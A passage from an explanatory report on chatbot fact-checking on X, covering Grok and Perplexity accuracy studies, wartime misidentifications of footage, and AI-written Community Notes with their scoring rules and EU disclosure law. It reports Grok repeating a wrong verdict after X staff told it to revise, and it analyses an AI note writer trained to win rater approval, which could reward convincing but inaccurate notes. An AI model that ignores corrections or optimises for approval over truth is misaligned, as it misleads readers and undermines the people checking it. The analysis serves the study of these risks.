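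The requests are also much less detailed than in the conversation experiments, where people explained what had convinced them. Most are little more than "is this true?", so the bot has to guess which part of the post the person doubts. Only 30% of the answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Those vague answers gave readers no source to open, although real sources reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

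### Who asks, and about whom

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok and Perplexity to check claims, made from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

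Both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same tendency. These figures cover only posts that someone chose to question, so they don't measure the share of all Republican posts that are false.

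The demand seems to have lasted. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used one of four common phrases. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 240,000 a month for Grok and those phrases alone. Renault and colleagues counted a little over 200,000 a month for both bots and every phrasing.

Grok called 51.4% of the questioned posts true, excluding those without a clear verdict. This is close to the even split between true and false used in most of the experiments. The figure depends on Grok's own judgement, but Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of 600. When that model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

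### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

The last figure is the right benchmark because it is roughly what another fact-checker would have scored on the same posts. Posts are often partly true, or true but misleading, and competent people rate them differently. Some of a bot's disagreements with a fact-checker are therefore ones that another fact-checker would also have had. Grok fell short of this benchmark by 9.5 points and Perplexity by 6.3, whereas comparing them with 100% would suggest that both were wrong nearly half the time.

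A chatbot could agree with fact-checkers more than 64% of the time. Suppose each fact-checker gives the best rating on 80% of posts, and no two ever make the same mistake. They would then agree with each other on 64% of posts (0.8 × 0.8), while a perfect checker would agree with each of them on 80%. On the same assumptions, Grok would give the best rating about 68% of the time and Perplexity about 72%.

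With a sample of only 100 posts, a figure like 54.5% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way if each post counts once. The differences between raters are somewhat more reliable because they all rated the same posts. Renault and colleagues report that both bots did significantly worse than the fact-checkers.

Even so, Wack and Warren summarise a later version of the paper, covering 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often (57.9% of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Wack and Warren don't say whether the Grok-3 figure comes from the bot's public replies or from the model queried directly. This matters because in the earlier version, Grok did better when the researchers queried it through its developer interface, and its agreement was then not significantly below the fact-checkers' own. The model may be nearly as good as another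 fact-checker while the bot on X is worse, perhaps because the bot has to answer briefly and relies on other posts.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false, and on the remaining third they differed less sharply. Republicans mostly ask Grok and Democrats mostly ask Perplexity, so the two sides could get opposite answers about the same post.

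The bots can also be wrong when they agree. NewsGuard reported that in June 2025 both bots' X accounts confirmed a false claim that a Chinese cargo plane had carried military aid to Iran.

Posts that display a Community Note offer another way to test the bots. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the first version of the paper by Renault and colleagues that the bots called true 21% to 28% of the posts that had notes marking them as misleading. Wack and Warren's figures imply that Grok did so for about a fifth of such posts in early 2026. Not all of these are mistakes, because Wack and Warren found that 37% of the displayed notes on posts Grok had called true dealt with context, framing or side details and did not dispute the central claim. Excluding those cases lowers Grok's share to about one in eight.

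### What changes when readers know it is Grok

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. The comparison is rough because those studies used different claims and participants.

When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Presumably Republicans were more receptive to Grok's, since it is mostly Republicans who ask Grok. DiGiuseppe and Robison got a similar result by telling people that ChatGPT favoured the other party, but here the model's name alone was enough to produce the difference.

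Every reply on X appears under the bot's name, so the condition that showed the name is the realistic one. If the same split holds on X, one side rejects more of Grok's correct answers, and the other probably accepts more of its wrong ones.

### How often people ask, and how many see the answer

Bobek and colleagues studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. The largest group of prompts, 37%, asked for general information, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify something. The researchers describe adoption as widespread but shallow, because 76.8% of the users in the sample called Grok only once.

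That figure probably understates how often people come back. If 1.67 million requests were 7.6% of all interactions, there were about 22 million interactions over roughly seven months, so the sample of 169,137 exchanges from twelve weeks can only be a few per cent of the total. If the sample caught one exchange in fifty, someone who had called Grok ten times and appeared in the sample at all would have looked like a one-time user about nine times in ten.

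The evidence that most of Grok's replies reach few people is stronger. The median reply was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Four in five prompts came from inside an existing thread, where casual readers seldom look. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public correction, though a few replies do reach a large audience.

The 17.8% is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues report for fact-checking requests. Language could explain most of the difference, because Renault and colleagues counted only requests in English. If they divided these by interactions in every language, the share among English interactions would be about 15.5%, assuming that 49% of interactions were in English, like the prompts in the other sample. If they divided by English interactions alone, language would not explain the difference.

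The two teams also identified requests differently. Bobek and colleagues had a language model sort every prompt by purpose, which catches unusual wording but also misclassifies some prompts. If the model recognised 80% of real verification requests and wrongly counted 10% of all other prompts as verification requests, a true share of 10% would be measured as 17%. The studies also covered different periods, and Bobek and colleagues' data included Grok's first weeks on X, when many people were trying it out.

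### An airport video in June 2025

In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes what happened when people asked Grok about it. The man who posted the video insisted it was real, challenged others to check it with Grok and tagged the bot himself. Grok said the video was likely fabricated. Users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it answered 312 times.

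The answers contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of them confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited text in the video reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Part of the problem was that accurate news made the fake plausible. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the airport with a missile on 4 May, and some of Grok's answers blamed the damage on that attack. For a second fake, a video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of real strikes, but these were not about the video. A chatbot that can't tell from an image whether it is genuine will look for matching news, which it will usually find in wartime.

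The inconsistency also let people choose the answer they liked. If each reply had a 31% chance of confirming the video, independently of the others, someone who asked three times would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one confirmation. Because the replies were public, a reader could also take a screenshot of a reply they liked from the thread without asking the chatbot themselves.

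The note appeared at about 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some answers still treated the footage as real. PolitiFact's articles helped models in a similar way in DeVerna and colleagues' evaluation.

DFRLab also describes a case in which Grok was consistent. In more than 170 answers about whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, it said it could not verify the claim. The user who posted the claim had posted it earlier as an April Fool's joke.

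### Real footage called old in 2026

RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that mentions of Grok reached 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. Several of Grok's worst mistakes after the attack involved dismissing real material. When users asked about a real video of fire running along drainage canals in Tehran, for example, Grok said it showed a 2017 wildfire in California.

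People attached Community Notes to Grok's reply and posted the 2017 footage. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok in the thread to revise its answer to match the note. Grok repeated the mistake and added that there were no verified reports of the exact scene. In the airport case a note had improved most of the answers, so human corrections help Grok but don't reliably override it. Grok also reasoned much as ChatGPT did when it denied the Maduro capture, treating a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had happened.

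A missile also hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, killing at least 160 people. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that within 24 hours Grok had attributed one video of the aftermath first to an attack in Pakistan and then to one in Kabul in 2021. Grok later told some users that footage of the strike was recent and from Minab. The German broadcaster DW confirmed that the Pakistani attack, in Peshawar in 2014, was unrelated. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) adds that Grok's answers varied with the wording and language of the question, and that people shared the wrong answers as confirmation.

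Some X users were already claiming that the school footage was recycled propaganda. Grok searches posts on X for recent information, so the rumour may have influenced the answers people used to check it.

Better evidence was available almost at once, because Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts 3 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. ASL19 describes Factnameh as its own project, and the number of mentions doesn't show how many of Grok's answers were right. But it suggests that Grok can pick up a new fact-check within hours of its publication.

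Grok may do more harm when it wrongly calls real footage false than when it accepts fakes, since people in He and colleagues' experiments resisted wrong "false" verdicts least. Such verdicts can also hurt third parties. RTÉ reports that in August 2025, Grok misidentified a news agency photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as a 2018 picture of a child in Yemen. The answer spread, and people publicly accused a French politician of disinformation for sharing the real photograph.

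Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news and images of conflict, but thinks its verdicts may be more right than wrong at scale. Both judgements fit the evidence. The comparison with fact-checkers averages across many kinds of posts, and only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was authentic. Because the average mostly reflects claims about stated facts, it could be fairly good even if Grok does badly on war footage.

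### Substitute or complement

X users also see checks from Community Notes, which is slower. Bobek and colleagues measured how long after a post each of these events happened. Each median covers only posts where that event happened.

| Event | Median time after the post |
|---|---|
| First verification request to Grok | 6 hours |
| First request for a Community Note | 7.5 hours |
| First written note | 10 hours |
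| First displayed note | 21 hours |

Grok and Community Notes also cover different posts. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren compared, 84% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% had one on display. X never displays notes that confirm a post, whereas about half of Grok's clear verdicts confirm the post. Grok therefore mostly gives readers answers where they would otherwise have had none.

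Grok may be substituting for the volunteers who write Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity for the three months after. The numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also noticed a drop in proposed notes and suspect that people are using Grok instead, but they say their data don't show that Grok caused the drop.

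The projection is based on only three months, which included the inauguration of a new US president. If that winter was unusually busy, activity would have fallen in spring anyway. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also treats Grok as only one possible influence on participation, along with changes to the notes system.

Bobek and colleagues lean towards calling the systems complementary, partly because posts that attracted more calls to Grok were no less likely to receive a displayed note. But every post in their data had at least one call, so they couldn't compare these posts with posts where nobody called Grok. Comparing posts would also miss the effect of any volunteers who stopped writing notes altogether because Grok seemed to make them pointless, since these volunteers would be absent from all posts.

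Grok's answers about the airport video improved when a note gave it something to cite. If Grok's speed discourages people from writing notes, the chatbot could become less accurate on new claims, for which it has the least other information.

### What the records leave out

None of these records shows what people believed afterwards. Impressions measure how often X displayed a reply, not whether anyone read it. Bobek and colleagues did not measure trust, and Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the answers. Renault and colleagues did measure belief in a survey experiment, but they chose what participants read, whereas people who call Grok into a thread pick the post themselves and may already have a side.

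Some people who tag Grok under a post aren't asking a question. Wack and Warren used Claude to sort the requests, and it classed 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as sincere. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, people who appeared more than once used Grok for debate more often than the others did (19% of their prompts against 10%). Someone who publicly asks "is this true?" may be challenging the person who wrote the post and expecting to persuade the bot to agree. The 353 calls under the airport video could have come from people who doubted it, people who believed it and wanted Grok to admit it was real, or people who enjoyed the contradictions.

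## AI-written notes that people vote on

Grok's replies on X appear without review, but X displays a Community Note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, but only people rate them. Raters have liked AI notes at least as much as human ones, and by June 2026 a single AI writer produced more than half of the notes displayed. The vote is a real check on that writer, but it measures whether people accept a note, not whether the note is true.

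### How X chooses which notes to display

Raters mark a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). If X simply averaged these ratings, the political side with more raters would decide. X instead uses *matrix factorisation*, which explains a large table of ratings by giving every rater and every note a few numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method while they worked at the company, then called Twitter. It predicts each rating as

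predicted rating = *μ* + *l* + *h* + *v* × *w*

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *l* is the rater's leniency and *h* is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is *v* and the note's is *w*. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so it accounts for the approval a note gets because of its slant. X judges the note on *h*, the approval that remains.

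The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), it infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and the scale it finds closely matches the left-right political spectrum.

Suppose 20 people rate each of two notes. For simplicity, let *μ* be 0.3, let every rater have average leniency (*l* = 0), and put left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1.

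| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10 left, 10 right | 16 left, 4 right |
| Who found it helpful | 8 left, 8 right | 16 left, 0 right |
| Share who found it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (*w*) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note's helpfulness (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For note B, the average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.3 + *h* − *w* = 1 and 0.3 + *h* + *w* = 0. Adding the two equations gives *h* = 0.2. A note needs an *h* of at least 0.40, so note B fails even though it is as popular as note A.

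Note A would not appear yet either, because the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that contribute nothing. With *k* real ratings, the score becomes

score = *h* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Note A's 20 ratings therefore give it a score of only 0.35. It would pass after 36 ratings of the same quality. This protects readers from notes that a handful of people happened to like, but it may also keep a good note on a little-seen post from ever appearing.

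X has added other rules and scoring models since 2022, including one that can display notes with fewer ratings, but the basic score still matters a great deal. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes an independent re-estimate that allowed for two kinds of disagreement between raters. In that re-estimate, a randomly chosen displayed note scored higher on helpfulness than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time.

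### How an AI earns the right to write

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain how the AI writer interface works. They are employees of SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. Anyone who accepts X's terms and has an account with a verified email address and phone number can connect an AI writer, but its first notes don't go to raters. Software examines the 50 most recent of them in three ways:

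- At least 95% must have links that open.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.
- A model trained on earlier ratings must give most of them passable scores for addressing the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true, which Miller and colleagues leave for the raters to judge. A note could pass all three with a working link to a page that doesn't support it.

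Once an AI writer is admitted, its daily limit depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total number of its recent notes. If raters find 20 of 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, the hit rate is 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on notes that attract enough ratings, a rate that would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

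X also decides which posts AI writers see. It supplies lists of posts that users have questioned, usually by requesting a note. The shortest list averages 428 posts a day. The longest averages 24,389 and includes posts where someone has asked Grok whether the content is true. Writers need a good record to use the longer lists.

Raters know when an AI wrote a note because purple text on the rating form labels it. The same label appears on the note's detail page, but someone who reads only the note under a post may not learn that an AI wrote it.

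### AI and human notes on the same posts

Overall, X displays a larger share of AI notes than of human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. But 17.6% of the human notes said the post was *not* misleading, and X never displays such notes. Without them, the human rate is about 10.8%. AI writers also work only on posts that users have already questioned, which probably attract more raters.

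Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes more closely. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI writer, which used Grok to search the web and X, and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The AI writer skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings to the AI-written and human-written notes.

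Only 814 of the posts had both an AI note and a human one, so Li and Bakker repeated their analysis on those. The table gives the average share of ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes, all posts | AI notes, posts with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 68.1% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Neutral | 76.8% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| Right-leaning | 67.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes, but right-leaning raters did so by the smallest margin. That margin is less secure than it appears in the table, because it was only about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters. In the same model, the margin was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters.

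The reason for this difference is unclear. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than people did, and right-leaning raters may trust those sources less. They may also have reacted to the AI label, since the comparison wasn't blind.

Compared with human notes, raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased. They marked both kinds as incorrect about equally often. But when they criticised an AI note, they were more likely to say that it wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where Grok and other chatbots have also done badly.

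### Why X displayed fewer of the AI notes

X displayed only 13.07% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, against 18.02% of the human notes, even though the AI notes had better ratings. The AI writer had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, whereas a person could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the human notes received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI notes.

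Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 51 ratings needs an unadjusted helpfulness of about 0.47 to reach the threshold, while a note with 22 needs about 0.56. This implies that the AI notes, which had fewer ratings, needed higher unadjusted helpfulness to reach it.

To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran the scoring algorithm again. Each note on a post now had the same raters and the same number of ratings. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. The share that would have qualified for display was 2.40% for AI and 1.89% for human notes, but that difference was not significant. (Both shares are low because discarding so many ratings pulled every score towards zero.)

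This method can't remove the effect of rating order, because a rater may learn the facts from one note and then judge the next one differently. The AI's lead is also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

A separate comparison supports timing as the main explanation. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Bakker tested only their own AI writer, but their results suggest that a competent AI can write notes that people accept about as readily as notes written by humans.

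### The writer that produces half the notes

AI's share of visible notes grew quickly. In an early Tow Center analysis reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, which described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

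Some of those accounts were probably X's own. In September 2026 Miller and colleagues described the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI built and runs through several accounts. From 2 to 29 June it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, though its notes received only 22% of ratings. It must meet the same entry tests and quotas as outside writers, and its code is public.

The Community Writer first chooses posts using a model that predicts which ones are likely to get a helpful note, based on their content, their author's record and how people are responding to them. The model keeps every post on the shortest list but only 17.1% of those on the longest.

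Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes. One is a standard model with detailed instructions, and the other has extra training on what people found helpful in the past. Each version can write up to three drafts or decline. Another model, also trained on ratings, picks the best draft from each.

The drafts then go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. A second compares the note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. A third uses screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check, for example, that a supposedly recycled picture appears in the older source.

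Once a submitted note has three ratings, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. If a note has not succeeded after one or three hours, the system may write a revised version.

The longest list contained 682,889 posts over four weeks. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946. For almost nine in ten of the posts with drafts, software discarded the drafts before anyone could vote on them. About nine in ten of the posts with a submitted note still ended up without one on display, though often because the Community Writer deleted its note or too few people rated it.

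Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human effort. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human note, displayed or not, and 30% had no AI note. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before the interface opened.

Their figures also suggest that AI notes replaced some human ones. For every 100 notes that X displayed daily before AI writers arrived, it later displayed 186. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, it accounted for about 97, leaving 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers. That would mean displayed human notes fell by at least 11%. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a share from June with a total from September and the amount of human writing varies with the news.

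Miller and colleagues also interpret the 42% generously, assuming that when there was no human note, contributors had seen the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up because the AI was usually faster. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer's was first 60% of the time.

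### Whether people are still in charge

When X announced its plan for AI-written notes in July 2025, it said humans were "still in charge," Indicator reported. This is true in one important sense, because X displays an AI-proposed note only after people have rated it, and it scores AI notes the same way as human ones.

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and X measures how widely they agree. X will therefore hide a correct note that one side refuses to accept, and it can show a false note that both sides find plausible. People can also protect a claim by voting against the note that corrects it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a story about Jacqueline Kennedy seeking methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Raters found the note helpful within about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then called for people to rate it unhelpful,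 and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but the Tow Center found at least twenty other appeals by that channel and another.

Blocking a note seems easier than promoting one. In Laprevotte's tests of the existing system, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0% of theirs displayed. New accounts are another weak point. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the standard model treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough of their ratings, so even people who join to help one side are initially treated as neutral.

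### A writer that learns from its judges

The Community Writer is trained to write notes that people will vote for. Earlier ratings influence which posts it chooses and what it deletes, as well as one of its drafting models and several of its filters. The quota also encourages outside writers to please raters, because those that do can publish more.

This is useful as long as raters approve notes for good reasons. If they reward clear wording and evidence that supports the claim, the writer will learn to provide both. But people often trust links without opening them, as Li and Aral found with AI search answers. If raters do the same, the writer can win approval by linking to a well-known news site, whether or not the article settles the question. The screenshot filter guards against some of these errors because it compares the note with its source, but most of the other steps predict whether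 raters will approve the note.

The value of the vote depends on how well raters can tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones. Suppose a writer proposes 2,000 notes, of which 1,900 are accurate. If raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones, X displays 380 accurate notes and 5 inaccurate ones, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.3%. If the writer gets better at making every note convincing and raters approve 20% of both kinds, X displays 380 accurate notes and 20 inaccurate ones. The error rate is then still 5%, although the writer's overall approval rate has risen slightly, from 19.25% to 20%.

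Errors by a dominant AI writer are also more likely to repeat, because a flaw in one system can affect notes on many posts in the same way, while thousands of volunteers make different mistakes. The checks on X also partly depend on each other. The Community Writer uses Grok models, Grok's public replies sometimes cite Community Notes, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok. One check could therefore repeat another's mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

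### Too few ratings

People can check only the notes they have time to read. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for display. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every main condition for display except a high enough score. About a third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings as good as those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

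More AI notes could make this shortage worse, which is why the Community Writer discards and deletes so many. AI writers seem to use raters' time well. R Street Institute counted about 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for each human-written note. But early deletion also moves part of the decision from people to a model. When the system withdraws a note after three ratings, it relies on a forecast of how other people would have rated it, and those people never get to rate it themselves.

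In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which lets people do more than vote. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the AI decides which suggestions to use in the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

Contributors' suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. The AI often accepted factual corrections and added context, but seldom accepted subjective judgements about policy. Even so, X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. Giving contributors more influence over the text also requires more of their time, which is already scarce.

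### Evidence that the notes are accurate and useful

The best reply to these doubts is that the notes people approve have mostly been right. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But those notes were written before X admitted AI writers, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines. The study shows that the vote can produce accurate results, but not that it still does when the main writer is an AI that has learned from earlier votes. To find out, professional fact-checkers could judge a random sample of displayed AI notes without knowing who wrote them.

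Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of Community Notes, offered Indicator a different defence, saying that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" because more of them are appearing. This is weak evidence on its own, since the number shown also depends on how many notes the AI writers submit. The ratings that Li and Bakker collected support his claim better, though they also measure approval.

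Notes that pass the vote influence readers. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in April 2022 and randomly chose who saw a note with a potentially misleading post. Those who saw a note that the algorithm scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The survey did not include wrong notes on accurate posts, so it can't show whether readers would resist them.

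Notes also reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% cut in the remaining fifth prevents only about 9% of all reposts. A note that appeared when half the reposts were still to come would prevent 23%, so faster AI writers could prevent many more reposts even if their notes were no better than human ones.

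## Design guidance and legal duties

Published advice on over-reliance recommends that designers help people check an AI's answers, while European law mostly requires companies to tell people that the answers come from an AI. The experiments give more support to helping people check answers, although no one seems to have tested a fact-checking chatbot that follows all the advice.

### Microsoft's guidance on over-reliance

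*Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams a procedure for finding and reducing over-reliance. The online version, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI is one of the main barriers to user success*, has two stages. Teams first work out what mistakes their system makes, how easily people notice them, how much harm the mistakes do and which users are most at risk. They then try to give people a realistic idea of what the system gets wrong and how often, signal when an answer needs checking, and make checking easy.

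The first goal concerns average accuracy, which doesn't help people identify which verdicts to reject. The other two are closer to what the simple model requires, because a signal or an easy check can lead people to follow right verdicts more often than wrong ones.

Microsoft warns that many of these remedies can backfire. Even incorrect explanations can raise trust, and so can the mere presence of sources. Both effects appeared in the experiments on presentation, so the company's advice to test each feature on users is sensible. Microsoft also notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so people could be less prepared for the errors that a more accurate chatbot still makes.

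The guidance is for products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. A fact-checker doesn't always have one, because a search during a breaking story may return the rumour itself. Most of the guidance is about people accepting wrong answers, so a team could follow it closely and still build a chatbot that makes people doubt true stories, unless the team also measured how often users rejected right answers.

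### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide an AI system must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes chatbots and bots on social networks among its examples of systems covered by this duty. The duty therefore applies to a fact-checking chatbot, whether it answers in a private window or under a post on X.

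AI Overviews probably need a notice too, although their case is less clear. The European Commission exempts search tools that only retrieve information, but an overview is generated text. The Commission also says that a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction.

Under a separate duty, an organisation that uses AI to publish text on matters of public interest must label the text as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot's news summary is exempt if only the user can see it, but Grok's public replies may not be, since anyone can read them.

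AI-written Community Notes raise the question of whether raters' votes count as human review. The European Commission takes review to mean that people with relevant knowledge examine a text's substance and at least check its facts. Community Notes raters need no such knowledge, and none of them takes legal responsibility for a note. If regulators decide on these grounds that votes are not enough, notes from a company's own AI writer would need a label that readers can easily see. A label on the note's detail page might not qualify, because the Commission rejects disclosures that people can easily miss.

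The guidelines are not binding, but Article 50 of the AI Act is. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

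The Act mentions automation bias in Article 14, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* gives the new dates for most high-risk rules as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to an ordinary fact-checking chatbot. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, as well as systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general fact-checker has a different purpose.

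Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a chatbot to notify people that they are using an AI, but it doesn't require the chatbot to be accurate, cite sources or admit uncertainty. The European Commission says the notice should help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. But the same notice appears with right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. People who open ChatGPT also already know they are using an AI. The notice is more useful on social media, where a reader might mistake a bot for a person.

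### An experiment on disclosure

A disclosure might still help if it led people to check more. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* with news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. They recruited 40 people at a research institute and excluded six who had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session. They had told everyone to read the disclosure, so people reading at home would presumably miss it more often.

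The remaining 34 participants read four articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the second and third, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, and the other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

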